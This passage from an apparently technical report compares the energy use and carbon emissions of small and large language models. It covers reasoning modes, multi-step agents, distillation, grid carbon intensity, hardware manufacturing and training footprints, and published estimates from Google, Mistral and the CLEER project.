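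Results on programming tasks were mixed. Moving from the 1.5B to the 7B base model raised accuracy by 16.8% and lowered energy per query by 40%, while adding reasoning to the 1.5B model raised accuracy by 17.3% and energy by 57%. At that level of accuracy, a larger model was clearly the more energy-efficient way to improve. At higher accuracy, reasoning was more efficient, with the 7B reasoning model gaining more accuracy per watt-hour than the 32B base model. Reasoning made results worse on common-sense and knowledge questions, where the 1.5B base model beat both the 1.5B and 7B reasoning models.

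The comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning because the base models were trained only to predict text. Operators rarely serve such models. The realistic alternative to a 1.5B reasoning model is a 32B model trained to follow instructions, which would score much higher than 45.7%. The sixfold advantage therefore reflects both reasoning and the reasoning model's extra training.

Comparing the reasoning versions with each other avoids this problem. On MATH500, the 7B reasoning model scored 89.6% and no size scored above 89.8%, so adding parameters beyond 7B barely improved accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the 32B model used 1.74 times as much energy as the 14B and gained 7.8% in accuracy. In both cases, the smaller model used less energy per right answer.

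Reasoning models of all sizes wrote correct answers of about the same length, but the small ones wrote much more when they were wrong, often repeating themselves in loops. Jin and colleagues estimate that stopping every answer at about 13,000 tokens would save 14% of the energy without reducing accuracy.

Dauner and Socher (2025), in *Energy costs of communicating with AI*, tested 14 models that people serve in practice, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 MMLU questions twice on an A100 GPU, once as multiple choice and once in free text. An OpenAI model graded the free-text answers. The emissions estimates assume 480 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour.

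| Model | Right answers out of 1,000 | Total emissions | Emissions per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 329 | 28 g | 0.08 g |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 776 | 427 g | 0.55 g |
| Cogito 70B, reasoning on | 849 | 1,341 g | 1.58 g |
| DeepSeek R1 70B, always reasons | 789 | 2,042 g | 2.59 g |

The most useful comparison is between a small model that reasons and a large one that doesn't. On the free-answer questions, reasoning raised Cogito 8B's emissions from 56 grams to 372 grams, close to the 418 grams emitted by Qwen2.5 72B, a model nine times its size. Qwen2.5 72B got 75.0% of these questions right. To match its emissions per right answer, Cogito 8B with reasoning would have needed to get about 67% right.

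Within the Cogito family, the 70B model without reasoning probably did better than the 8B with reasoning. The 70B got 76.4% of the free-answer questions right, while the 8B wasn't among the top three and so scored at most 75%. With reasoning on, the 70B emitted about 929 grams on those questions. Dauner and Socher report that reasoning multiplied emissions by 4 to 6, so without it the 70B would have emitted roughly 155 to 230 grams, well below the 8B's 372.

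This estimate is uncertain, partly because a 70B model at 16 bits needs 140 GB and the A100 has 80 GB of memory. The larger models must have run compressed or partly outside the card, which would affect their energy use. The questions covered history, law and philosophy as well as mathematics, so many depended on knowledge.

Reasoning seems to add proportionally more energy to small models than to large ones. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of 39 models on German public-sector work, paired reasoning models with plain ones of roughly similar size:

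| Reasoning model | Plain model | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Gemma 2 2B | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 671B | Mistral Large 3 675B | 1.7 |

The pairs come from different developers, and the first also differs in size, so the trend is only suggestive. But *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* also reports that Qwen3.5 0.8B used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models because it reasons by default. In the same tests, Qwen2.5 7B used about nine times as much energy per token as Qwen2.5 0.5B. Leaving reasoning on can therefore cancel all the energy saved by choosing a much smaller model.

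Limiting answer length controls the extra energy used by longer reasoning, but it can reduce accuracy. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system that hands arithmetic, algebra and logic to ordinary programs and leaves word problems to a small language model. With a limit of 30 tokens, the system got 79.7% right and used 0.031 Wh per prompt. With 512 tokens, it got 99.0% right and used 0.211 Wh. Each additional right answer took about 0.94 Wh, about 25 times the average per right answer at the lower limit. A larger model would have been more efficient if it could supply those additional answers using less than 0.94 Wh each.

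### Agents that take many steps

A weak model's errors waste more energy when it runs as an agent, because one mistake can spoil all the work before it. Siraj and Barbati measured GPU energy per completed task for models of several sizes on a consumer graphics card. Besides the running-total task described earlier, they tested a harder one in which the agent had to keep track of a customer's five orders and make one correct tool call at each step.

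| Model | Energy per step | 10-step task | 20-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23 J | 0.2 kJ | 1.5 kJ | None completed |
| Qwen3 8B | 73 J | 0.7 kJ | 3.0 kJ | 48.4 kJ |
| Qwen3 14B | 128 J | 1.8 kJ | 3.6 kJ | 31.7 kJ |
| Ministral 3 3B | 50 J | 0.3 kJ | 1.8 kJ | None completed |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75 J | 0.6 kJ | 1.8 kJ | 12.2 kJ |
| Ministral 3 14B | 129 J | 1.0 kJ | 3.0 kJ | 21.8 kJ |

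At 10 steps, the smallest model listed for each family used the least energy per completed task. The even smaller Qwen3 0.6B used as much energy per step as the 1.7B but failed more often, so it needed more energy per completed 10-step task, at 0.9 kilojoules. At 50 steps, neither of the two smallest models in the table completed a task, and Qwen3 14B used less energy per completed task than the 8B. Beyond 50 to 60 steps, the largest model in the test, Qwen3.8 27B, used the least of all 15 models. In the easier running-total task, it never used the least, even at 150 steps. The task length at which a larger model starts to use less energy therefore can't be predicted from model size alone.

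Some of these figures are based on very few successes. Qwen3 8B's 48.4 kilojoules, for example, implies that only about one of its 15 runs reached 50 steps without an error. The late-token effect also appears here. Over a 150-step run, energy per step rose as much as fourfold for the smallest models and at most 25% for the largest.

In these tests every model had to take the same number of steps, but real agents can take extra turns, and weaker ones often need them. For example, when Abkin and colleagues compared numerical precisions, the version that used less energy per token sometimes lost its advantage because it made malformed tool calls, gave wrong answers and needlessly reran tests that had already passed.

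Extra turns can also help a small model answer correctly. *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (2025) reports results for two kinds of agent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Reflexion reviews a failed attempt and tries again. LATS explores several lines of reasoning as branches of a tree and keeps the most promising.

| Llama 3.1 model and method | Right answers | Energy per question | Energy per right answer |
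|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Reflexion | 38% | 42 Wh | 109 Wh |
| 8B, LATS | 80% | 23 Wh | 28 Wh |
| 70B, Reflexion | 67% | 348 Wh | 520 Wh |
| 70B, LATS | 82% | 158 Wh | 193 Wh |

With tree search, the 8B model came within two points of the 70B while using a seventh of the energy. Some of the energy gap comes from the hardware, because the 70B ran on eight A100s without batching and used eight times as much energy as the 8B even for a plain chat answer. Delavande and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.5 with batching. If that ratio applied here, the 70B would still use about twice as much energy per right answer as the 8B with tree search. The accuracy gap is also too small to trust, since the test had only 50 questions and two points is a single question.

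The agents could look up facts with a tool, which probably explains why the small model did so well on questions that would otherwise depend on the model's own knowledge. Even so, 23 Wh is about 70 times what the same 8B model used for a chat answer. Returns also diminished quickly. An early 4% gain in Reflexion's accuracy took another 9 seconds, and a later gain of the same size took about 270 seconds.

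Some tasks are beyond a small model, however many turns it takes. *SWEnergy* (Tripathy, Harshit and Vaidhyanathan, 2025) tested four coding agents, each with Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B, on 50 real software bugs. The eight combinations of agent and model used an average of 23 to 216 kilojoules per run, and seven of them fixed nothing. AutoCodeRover with Qwen3 1.7B fixed 4% of the bugs at 208 kilojoules per run, or about 5,200 kilojoules (1.4 kWh) per fix. A larger model that fixed half of the bugs could use 12 times as much energy per run and still use less per fix. The study didn't test a larger model, so whether one would achieve this on the same machine is unknown.

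### Paying for tokens or for parameters

Turning on reasoning often adds about as much energy use as moving to a larger model. Across Yang and Armour's 44 pairs at full load, reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average, slightly more than the threefold increase Verma found between 8B and 32B models. When the two options use similar energy, the better choice is whichever improves the answers more, which depends on the kind of question.

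A small model that reasons longer is more efficient than a larger one when it already has the knowledge, or can look it up, and mainly needs more steps to work through the problem. School and competition mathematics fit this description, provided the model has been trained to reason and its answers stay within a few thousand tokens. The small model also has to be reasonably capable already. Sadhukhan and colleagues calculate that a 1.7B or 4B model that writes up to 5,000 tokens is usually less efficient than a larger model.

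A larger model uses less energy than a small one that reasons longer when the task is recalling facts or choosing from a list. In the second case, a direct answer is only a token or two, and any reasoning multiplies that many times. The larger model also uses less energy once the small one starts to loop or fail long tasks, because the small model's longest answers then use energy but are unusable.

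Within one service, the small model can be better for some tasks and the larger one for others. *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated pair of models. On easy tasks, the small model finishes sooner and uses less energy. As tasks get harder, it needs more and more tokens. It first becomes slower than the large model while still using less energy, and on the hardest tasks the large model is faster and uses less energy.

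Sorting questions by difficulty saves a modest amount of energy. Jin and colleagues calculated that a perfect sorter would use 1.75 kWh by sending each question to the smallest reasoning model that does well at its difficulty level. Sending every question to the largest reasoning model took 2.03 kWh on LiveCodeBench and 2.20 kWh on MATH500, so the saving is 14–20%, before counting the energy used by the sorter and its mistakes.

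## From electricity to carbon: grids, hardware and training

When two models run on the same grid, the ratio of their emissions from electricity is the same as the ratio of their energy use. The carbon ratio differs from the energy ratio only if the models run on different grids, or if the carbon total includes emissions from making the processors and training the models.

### Two grids

*Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives average carbon intensities for three grids in 2023. Québec, which relies on hydro and wind, emitted 31 grams per kilowatt-hour. California emitted 262, and PacifiCorp East, a coal and gas grid covering Utah, Wyoming and parts of neighbouring states, emitted 647. The estimates below use the small model from the earlier examples, at 0.1 Wh per attempt, and the large one, at 0.3 Wh.

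| Emissions per attempt | Québec | PacifiCorp East |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3 mg | 65 mg |
| Large model | 9 mg | 194 mg |

The large model in Québec emits a seventh as much as the small model in Utah, so the small model would emit more per acceptable answer even if it were always right. In general, location reverses the ranking by operational emissions when the grids' carbon intensities differ by a larger factor than the models' energy use per acceptable answer.

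This is mostly a reason to use Québec's grid, since moving the small model there would cut its emissions to 3 mg. The comparison between grids matters to the choice of model size only when the small model has to run in one place, for example because a company requires its data to stay on its own machines.

Training is easier to move to a low-carbon grid than serving is, because no user is waiting for an answer. *Compress-Distill* (2026), a study of training small models on large models' reasoning, estimates that its work in Finland used 567 kWh and produced 45 kg of carbon emissions, at 79 grams per kilowatt-hour. The same work would have produced 367 kg on PacifiCorp East's grid.

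Annual averages are a rough guide to the effect of extra demand. A sharp rise in demand generally brings fossil-fuel plants online, so the extra electricity can be dirtier than the average (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*).

### Sharing out the hardware

Embodied carbon is usually assigned to an answer by processor time, as in Fernandez and colleagues' formula. A cleaner grid lowers the emissions from electricity but not the embodied carbon, which then makes up a larger share of the total.

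Nguyen and colleagues used this method with Llama models of 1B, 3B and 7B parameters on two Nvidia cards, the RTX 6000 Ada from 2023 and the much less powerful T4 from 2018. They measured only the GPU's energy use, timed answers of 150 tokens and assumed each card lasts five years. They estimated manufacturing emissions of 26.6 kg for the RTX 6000 Ada and 10.3 kg for the T4, based on chip area and memory size.

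With one request at a time, the T4 used 28% less energy than the newer card for the 1B model and 20% less for the 7B, but 1.4 times as much for the 3B. In larger batches, the T4 used up to 2.9 times as much energy, and it ran out of memory with the bigger models. For the 1B model, embodied carbon reached these shares of total emissions:

| Card | Québec | California | PacifiCorp East |
|---|---|---|---|
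| T4 | up to 19.7% | up to 2.8% | up to 1.2% |
| RTX 6000 Ada | up to 30.7% | up to 5.0% | up to 2.1% |

The highest shares come from a lightly loaded card. A share of 30.7% in Québec implies that the newer card drew only about 44 watts, although its rated maximum is 300. At 300 watts, the share would be about 6%.

Embodied carbon made up a smaller share of the larger models' emissions, because energy use grew faster with model size than running time did. Counting it therefore narrows the relative gap in emissions between sizes. Nguyen and colleagues didn't score the answers, so their results don't show which size emits the least per acceptable answer.

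Dividing manufacturing emissions by time also leaves open how to count a processor's idle hours. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (Attieh, Mickus and colleagues, 2026) spreads the emissions over the hours in use instead of the whole working life. If a processor is in use a quarter of the time, this assigns four times as much embodied carbon to each hour of use.

### Published manufacturing footprints

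Nvidia has since published figures several times higher than the academic estimates. Its *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* puts a board with eight H100s at 1,312 kg, or 164 kg per processor. Memory accounts for 42% of this, about 68 kg per processor, which is more than twice Nguyen and colleagues' estimate for the whole RTX 6000 Ada. The H100 has more memory, and its memory is more complex, so the two figures needn't match. But the academic method also leaves out parts such as the cooling components, which make up 18% of Nvidia's total.

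| Estimate | What it covers | Emissions per processor |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | RTX 6000 Ada, chip and memory | 27 kg |
| Wu and colleagues | H100 and the server's ordinary processor | 73 kg |
| Nvidia | H100, with its share of the board | 164 kg |
| Nvidia | B200, with its share of the board | 284 kg |
| Morrison and colleagues | H100, with its share of the whole server | 463 kg |

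Morrison and colleagues took the last figure from an earlier study of another model, and it isn't a measurement of an H100 server. Nvidia's figures exclude the rest of the server and any emissions after the product leaves the factory, so the true total for an H100 in use must be above 164 kg.

Making a B200 emits 73% more carbon than making an H100, but the newer processor also does more computation. Nvidia calculates that embodied carbon per unit of computation falls by 24%, though an operator gets that benefit only by keeping the processor busy.

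In Verma's measurements at a batch of 64, the 32B model used three times as much energy per token as the 8B, but only about 1.7 times as much processor time. The table uses these measurements to show how a higher manufacturing figure affects the ratio of the two models' emissions per token, assuming H100s that are always busy and last four years. Texas stands for the grid in Austin, at 332 grams per kilowatt-hour.

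| Emissions from making each processor | Québec | Texas | PacifiCorp East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 27 kg | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 164 kg | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 463 kg | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The choice of figure hardly matters on an ordinary grid. This agrees with BIRDS, in which electricity caused over 95% of the damage. The choice matters in Québec, where, at a ratio of 2.2, the small model needs a success rate of 41% rather than 30% to match a large model that succeeds 90% of the time.

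Idle time strengthens the effect. On the quiet server from the earlier example, with a request every 1.25 seconds, the large model used 1.35 times as much energy per request as the small one. In Québec, that electricity accounts for 1.5 mg of emissions per request with the small model and 2.0 mg with the large one. If manufacturing an H100 emits 164 kg, it adds 1.6 mg per request for either model, and the ratio of total emissions falls to 1.17. If it emits 463 kg, the ratio falls to 1.09.

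These examples assume that both models run on the same processor. If the small model runs on a smaller card, its embodied carbon falls too. If the large model needs several processors, its footprint includes the embodied carbon of all of them, even any that spend most of their time waiting for the others. Counting manufacturing could then widen the gap between the two models.

### Training, divided by requests

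Fernandez and colleagues illustrate the training term of their formula with OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's total emissions per request depend heavily on how much people use it until it has served at least tens of billions of requests. More efficient serving raises this threshold, because training then accounts for a larger share of the emissions per request.

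Morrison and colleagues supply the data for that example and for the 13B model in the same family. They estimate that training emitted 52 tonnes for the 7B and 101 tonnes for the 13B. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the models' technical report, gives about 154 tonnes for the two together (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Morrison and colleagues then sent 2,400 chat prompts to each model on one H100, at three rates. Suppose that training counts as negligible once it adds less than a tenth to the emissions from serving:

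| Load | 7B, serving one request | 13B, serving one request | 7B, requests needed | 13B, requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests at once | 2.5 mg | 4.6 mg | 209 billion | 221 billion |
| 8 per second | 6.8 mg | 7.9 mg | 77 billion | 128 billion |
| 1 per second | 50 mg | 53 mg | 10.5 billion | 18.9 billion |

At one request per second, a single H100 would take over 300 years to serve 10.5 billion requests. Only a very popular model passes these thresholds, and one trained at a university and used by a few laboratories never will. The serving figures omit the energy used to keep the model in memory between requests, so the real thresholds are probably somewhat lower.

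In this family, the 13B emits about 1.9 times as much carbon as the 7B in training and 1.8 times as much in serving at full load, so including training makes little difference to the overall ratio. At one request per second, the ratio for serving is only 1.08. Including training raises it to 1.5 if each model serves a billion requests in its lifetime, and to 1.16 if each serves ten billion.

Training a smaller model doesn't always emit less carbon. Developers often train small models on far more text than they need, to make them better for their size. Morrison and colleagues list training emissions of 107 tonnes for Llama 3.2 1B, slightly more than for OLMo 2 13B, and 62 tonnes for Llama 2 13B. Compared with Llama 2 13B, the 1B model would have to serve about 10 billion requests at full load before its lower emissions per request offset its higher training emissions. Meta's figures assume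 that processors draw full power throughout training, so they are probably somewhat high.

Most published training figures cover only the final run. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted everything that went into Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, including failed runs and experiments. Development took 82% of the computing time, so counting only the final runs understates the total about fivefold. If the same held for OLMo 2, the thresholds in the table would be about five times higher.

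Counting development emissions requires deciding how to divide them between model sizes. The final runs for the shared base models emitted 105 tonnes for the 7B and 503 tonnes for the 32B, a ratio of 4.8. Experiments added 2,757 tonnes, and generating training data added 675. Dividing these additional emissions in proportion to the final runs keeps the ratio at 4.8. Dividing them equally, on the grounds that both models use the same recipe, lowers it to 1.2.

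Training a model to reason produced much lower emissions than training its base model. For the 32B model, the extra training emitted 33 tonnes, or 6.5% of the base model's total. That was 17 times as much as the extra training emitted for the version that answers directly.

Serving takes most, but not nearly all, of the power large companies use for AI. Fernandez and colleagues cite reports that its share is 70% at Meta and 60% at Google. If the rest goes to training and experiments, they add 43% to the energy for serving at Meta and 67% at Google. The figures date from 2022 and cover all kinds of AI. They suggest that companies replace models, or start new experiments, too quickly for training to become negligible.

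### Small models that learned from large ones

Distillation means training a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Part of the student's quality comes from the teacher's training, and a comparison that leaves out that training can make the small model look too good.

The extra energy used for distillation is easy to measure. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) used OLMo 2 32B to teach models of 1B, 7B and 13B on a single H100. They compared this with fine-tuning the same models on existing examples. They measured quality as the average share of the teacher's benchmark scores that each model reached.

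| Student | Direct fine-tuning | Quality | Distillation | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.0 kWh | 0.69 | 16.9 kWh | 0.70 |
| 7B | 19.5 kWh | 0.90 | 28.4 kWh | 0.78 |
| 13B | 34.6 kWh | 0.99 | 42.5 kWh | 0.82 |

Running the teacher took 11 kWh regardless of the student's size, which was about two-thirds of the total energy for the 1B student. Saving the teacher's output and reusing it spreads that energy over multiple training runs. Distilled students needed slightly less training than the others, so distillation would use less energy overall after about ten training runs for the 1B student and four for the 13B.

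Distilling the 1B model took 9.9 kWh more than fine-tuning it directly, a tiny amount for a busy service. If the distilled model could replace a 7B model, it would save that much energy within about 87 million tokens, or some 220,000 answers of 400 tokens. But it reached only 70% of the teacher's scores, against 90% for the directly trained 7B model, so it wasn't a substitute.

Attieh and colleagues found a clearer benefit in translation. Distillation raised Qwen3 0.6B's score for English to Icelandic from 28 to 48, close to its 8B teacher's 52. The student had to translate about 10 million tokens before its savings offset the emissions from distilling it. Smaller models built only for translation needed between 0.3 and 3.8 billion tokens to break even when working in batches, because batching shrinks the difference in emissions per token between student and teacher.

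None of these thresholds depends on the teacher's original training, which has already happened whichever model the operator uses. That training matters when someone publishes a footprint per answer or compares the student with an unrelated model. Attieh and colleagues describe three ways to assign its emissions: all to the student, none to the student, or an equal share to each of several students. They assigned all of them to the student in their main tests, where the teacher existed only to produce a student. For Qwen3 they assigned none, because its training emissions aren't public.

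The rule can decide which model looks better. Suppose training a 32B model emitted 503 tonnes, and distilling it into a 7B model emitted another 105. The 7B then serves 90 billion requests at 2.5 mg each, and the 32B serves 10 billion at 7.5 mg each.

| How to assign the 503 tonnes | 7B, per request | 32B, per request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the teacher | 3.7 mg | 58 mg | 16 |
| Half to each | 6.5 mg | 33 mg | 5.1 |
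| By number of requests served | 8.7 mg | 12.5 mg | 1.4 |
| All to the student | 9.3 mg | 7.5 mg | 0.8 |

The two models together emit 908 tonnes in every row. Assigning all the emissions to the teacher counts none for the quality the student gains from it, and assigning them all to the student counts none for the teacher's own answers. Splitting them in proportion to requests served avoids both problems and seems the fairest basis for a published footprint, but it requires usage figures that companies rarely release. It also counts a short answer the same as a long one.

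An operator choosing between two finished models can ignore all four rules, because the next request will emit either 2.5 or 7.5 mg, depending on which model they choose. A developer deciding whether to train a 32B model only to distill it should count the full 503 tonnes.

### Mistral's rule of proportion

In July 2025, the French developer Mistral AI published a life-cycle study of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123B parameters according to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*. Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed the results. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent for a 400-token answer from its chat assistant, including a share of the emissions from making the servers. It also reports 20,400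 tonnes for the model as of January 2025, but the company describes this both as the footprint of training and as the total after 18 months of use, so the split between the two is unclear. If it were all from training, the assistant would have to write about 18 billion such answers to match that amount.

Mistral also states that impacts are "roughly proportional to model size", so a model ten times bigger has about ten times the impact for the same number of tokens. It refers to benchmarks but doesn't publish them. The measurements below, all of dense models, can be used to test this claim. The last column assumes that energy grows by the same factor with each doubling in size.

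| Measurement | Ratio of parameters | Ratio of energy | Implied ratio for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delavande and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 8.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| *TokenPowerBench*, Llama 3 1B and 70B | 70 | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Lambert and Luccioni, OLMo 2 1B and 13B | 13 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Verma, Qwen3 8B and 32B | 4 | 2.7–3.0 | 5.2–6.2 |
| Morrison and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, all requests at once | 1.9 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
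| Morrison and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, one request per second | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Only one of the six suggests that energy use rises in proportion to model size, and it extrapolates to a tenfold increase from two fairly similar sizes. The others imply that a tenfold increase in size multiplies energy use by about 1.3 to 6. Including manufacturing emissions doesn't make the footprint proportional to size either, since processor time grew even more slowly than energy use in Verma's tests. The AI Energy Score leaderboard shows much steeper increases, but only where the larger model answered single requests on several mostly idle processors.

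The rule fits training better. Olmo 3's 32B base model has 4.6 times as many parameters as the 7B, and its final run emitted 4.8 times as much. But the rule works only if both models are trained on similar amounts of text, as the 107 tonnes for Llama 3.2 1B show. Applying it to a mixture-of-experts model also requires deciding whether size means total or active parameters.

Mistral AI sensibly concludes that users should choose a model of the right size for the job, but its rule overstates the savings from a small one. For an 8B and a 32B model, the rule gives an energy ratio of 4, while the measured ratio is about 3. This makes the 8B model's break-even success rate look lower than it is.

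## Services in use, and estimates of what smaller models would save

Companies that run popular assistants know how much traffic they get, how full their batches are and how long their machines sit idle, but they publish very little of this. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has released figures that compare the energy use of its own models. Google has published one detailed account of a service in use. Most other figures are outsiders' estimates based on open models.

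### What Google metered

Elsworth and colleagues added up the energy of every model behind the Gemini app, including the models that classify, rank and route prompts. They took readings from the machines' power supplies for a day or more at a time and divided by the number of prompts. This is how they break down the median text prompt of May 2025:

| Where the energy goes | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
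| AI processors at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory beside them | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Machines kept idle for surges and breakdowns | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | |

The total excludes training, users' devices and the networks outside the data centre. Google's narrower figure of 0.10 Wh counts only the AI processors in its most efficient data centres. The lower efficiency of the average data centre accounts for 0.04 Wh of the 0.14 Wh difference, and other equipment accounts for the remaining 0.10 Wh.

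Counting that equipment probably narrows the gap between model sizes a little. In Verma's tests, a 32B model used three times as much processor energy per token as an 8B model but only 1.7 times as much processor time. If the rest of the server uses energy in proportion to time, and adds 0.06 Wh for every 0.14 Wh that the small model's processors use, the energy ratio falls from 3 to about 2.6. If the large model succeeds 90% of the time, the small model's break-even success rate then rises from 30% to about 34%.

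Idle machines account for only a tenth of Google's total. At the university that Lei and colleagues monitored, serving jobs used 48% of their energy while almost inactive. The two studies define idleness differently, but a company with Google's traffic clearly wastes a smaller share of its energy on idling. Static power, which makes the energy use of large models look relatively low on a quiet server, should therefore matter much less in a service like Gemini.

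### A median of models

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and counted prompts up the list until they reached the halfway point. Their published figure of 0.24 Wh is the average for the model that served that middle prompt, so it isn't the energy of a typical prompt in the usual sense.

This method hides the most energy-hungry prompts, and it can also jump when traffic moves between models. Imagine an app with three models:

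| Model | Energy per prompt | Share of prompts, first year | Share, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 Wh | 45% | 55% |
| Medium | 0.24 Wh | 30% | 20% |
| Large | 2.00 Wh | 25% | 25% |
| Median by Google's method | | 0.24 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Mean | | 0.62 Wh | 0.60 Wh |

The median falls by 58% although no model has become more efficient, and the app's mean energy use per prompt falls by only 2%. Google chose the median because a few prompts that get very long answers or go to rarely used models would distort the mean. The median is a fair choice for describing an ordinary prompt, but total energy use depends on the mean.

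Google's best-known claim is that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. The improvements they list include mixture-of-experts designs, quantization and small models distilled from larger ones, such as Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite. They add that smaller models can run in larger batches without making users wait longer. Smaller models may therefore account for much of the 23-fold gain, but Google doesn't give their share or say how the quality of answers changed over the year.

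Google's figure of 0.03 grams of carbon emissions per prompt takes into account its purchases of clean electricity. With those purchases, its electricity is counted as emitting 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with 345 grams for the grids that supply its data centres. At the grids' rate, the same prompt would cause about 0.09 grams of emissions, including 0.01 grams from making the hardware. The choice of rate doesn't affect the energy ratio between two Gemini models, which Google doesn't publish.

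### Estimating production use from open models

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, by researchers at Microsoft, estimates what large open models would use in a busy data centre. The calculation has four inputs:

energy per query = data-centre overhead × server power × tokens written ÷ tokens written per second by the whole server

For most models, the server has eight H100s and draws about 70% of its 10.2-kilowatt maximum. The speeds come from Nvidia's published tests of fully loaded servers. The researchers drew 10,000 random combinations of power, overhead and answer length (median 300 tokens) and reported the median result.

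| Model | Energy per query |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.06 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.39 Wh |
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | 0.63 Wh |
| All three models above 200B, pooled | 0.31 Wh |

At full load, the Llama 405B uses 4.3 times as much energy as the Llama 70B and has 5.8 times the parameters. In this method, the energy ratio comes almost entirely from speed. A server drawing 7.1 kilowatts, with 20% overhead, would have to generate about 7,900 tokens per second to match the 70B's figure and about 1,800 to match the 405B's. Outside measurements listed in the paper give similar ratios, 4.2 and 5.3. If the 405B succeeds 90% of the time, the 70B uses less energy per acceptable answer whenever it succeeds more than 21% of the time. The paper doesn't score the answers, but a 70B model should exceed that rate on most ordinary work.

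For answers about 15 times as long as usual, the pooled estimate rises to 3.91 Wh. That figure is probably too low, because the method leaves out the slowdown that long stored text causes.

The Microsoft researchers' 0.31 Wh is close to Google's 0.24 Wh and to the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in June 2025 for an average ChatGPT query. Altman didn't explain what that figure covered. The agreement suggests that the estimates are of the right order of magnitude, but it doesn't show how model size affects energy use, because neither Google nor OpenAI disclosed the sizes of their models.

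### Why test-bench figures run high

The Microsoft researchers find that tests and estimates that ignore batching overstate a large service's energy use by 4 to 20 times. For Llama 3.1 70B, they estimate 0.09 Wh per query, while AI Energy Score measured 1.72 Wh, or about 1.01 Wh after adjusting for 8-bit storage.

Dividing every test-bench figure by ten wouldn't fix this, because the error differs from model to model. The International Energy Agency's estimates, adjusted in the same way, are about 1.25 Wh for Mixtral 8×22B and 2.25 Wh for DeepSeek R1. R1 uses 1.8 times as much energy as Mixtral on those figures, but more than ten times as much on the Microsoft figures. A break-even success rate based on the wrong ratio could be 50% when it should be 9%.

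Averages can mislead here too, because a minority of answers are much longer than the rest. The researchers calculate that a billion ordinary queries would use 0.73 GWh, including a 31% allowance for uneven traffic, spare machines and networking. Without that allowance, the mean is about 0.56 Wh per query, nearly twice the median of 0.31 Wh.

If one query in ten needs a long reasoning answer, the total for a billion queries rises to 1.7 GWh, and the long queries use about 60% of it. An operator looking for savings should therefore start with the long queries, but a small model is also most likely to fail on them.

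### Inferring closed models from their speed

Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much energy GPT, Claude or Gemini uses. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, founded by Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, released an estimate called CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). The group first measured more than 20 open models, from 20B to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs with different processors, batch sizes and software. It then matched each closed model to the open models that perform most like it in use, and took an energy range from those models' measured power curves. According to Saporiti (2026), in *Energia, quanto consuma l'intelligenza artificiale?*, the main clue is speed.

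Speed is an imperfect guide to energy use. In the earlier H100 estimates, a user would see the same speed whether the processor served one request or 64, but energy per token differed 64-fold. CLEER can narrow the range only by assuming realistic batch sizes and calibrating against the few figures that companies have released. A speed-based estimate could be quite inaccurate if a company runs its best model in small batches to keep customers happy, or spreads it over extra processors.

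Gemini requires a separate method because outsiders can't measure the energy use of Google's own chips, which it runs on. The Sustainable AI Group starts from Google's published figure for processor energy and adjusts it for each model's observed performance. CLEER's Gemini estimates are therefore not an independent check on Google's account.

CLEER's main results are these:

- For the same task, the choice of model can change energy use more than 30-fold.
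- The more capable tiers, such as Claude Opus, Gemini Pro and OpenAI's Sol, use nearly four times as much energy on average as light tiers such as Haiku, Flash and Terra.
- A typical session with an agent uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy one over 100 times as much.
- In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model has the higher estimated energy use.

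According to the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, these comparisons assume that every model reads and writes the same number of tokens. This isolates energy per token but ignores differences in answer length. A light model could lose its fourfold advantage by writing longer answers.

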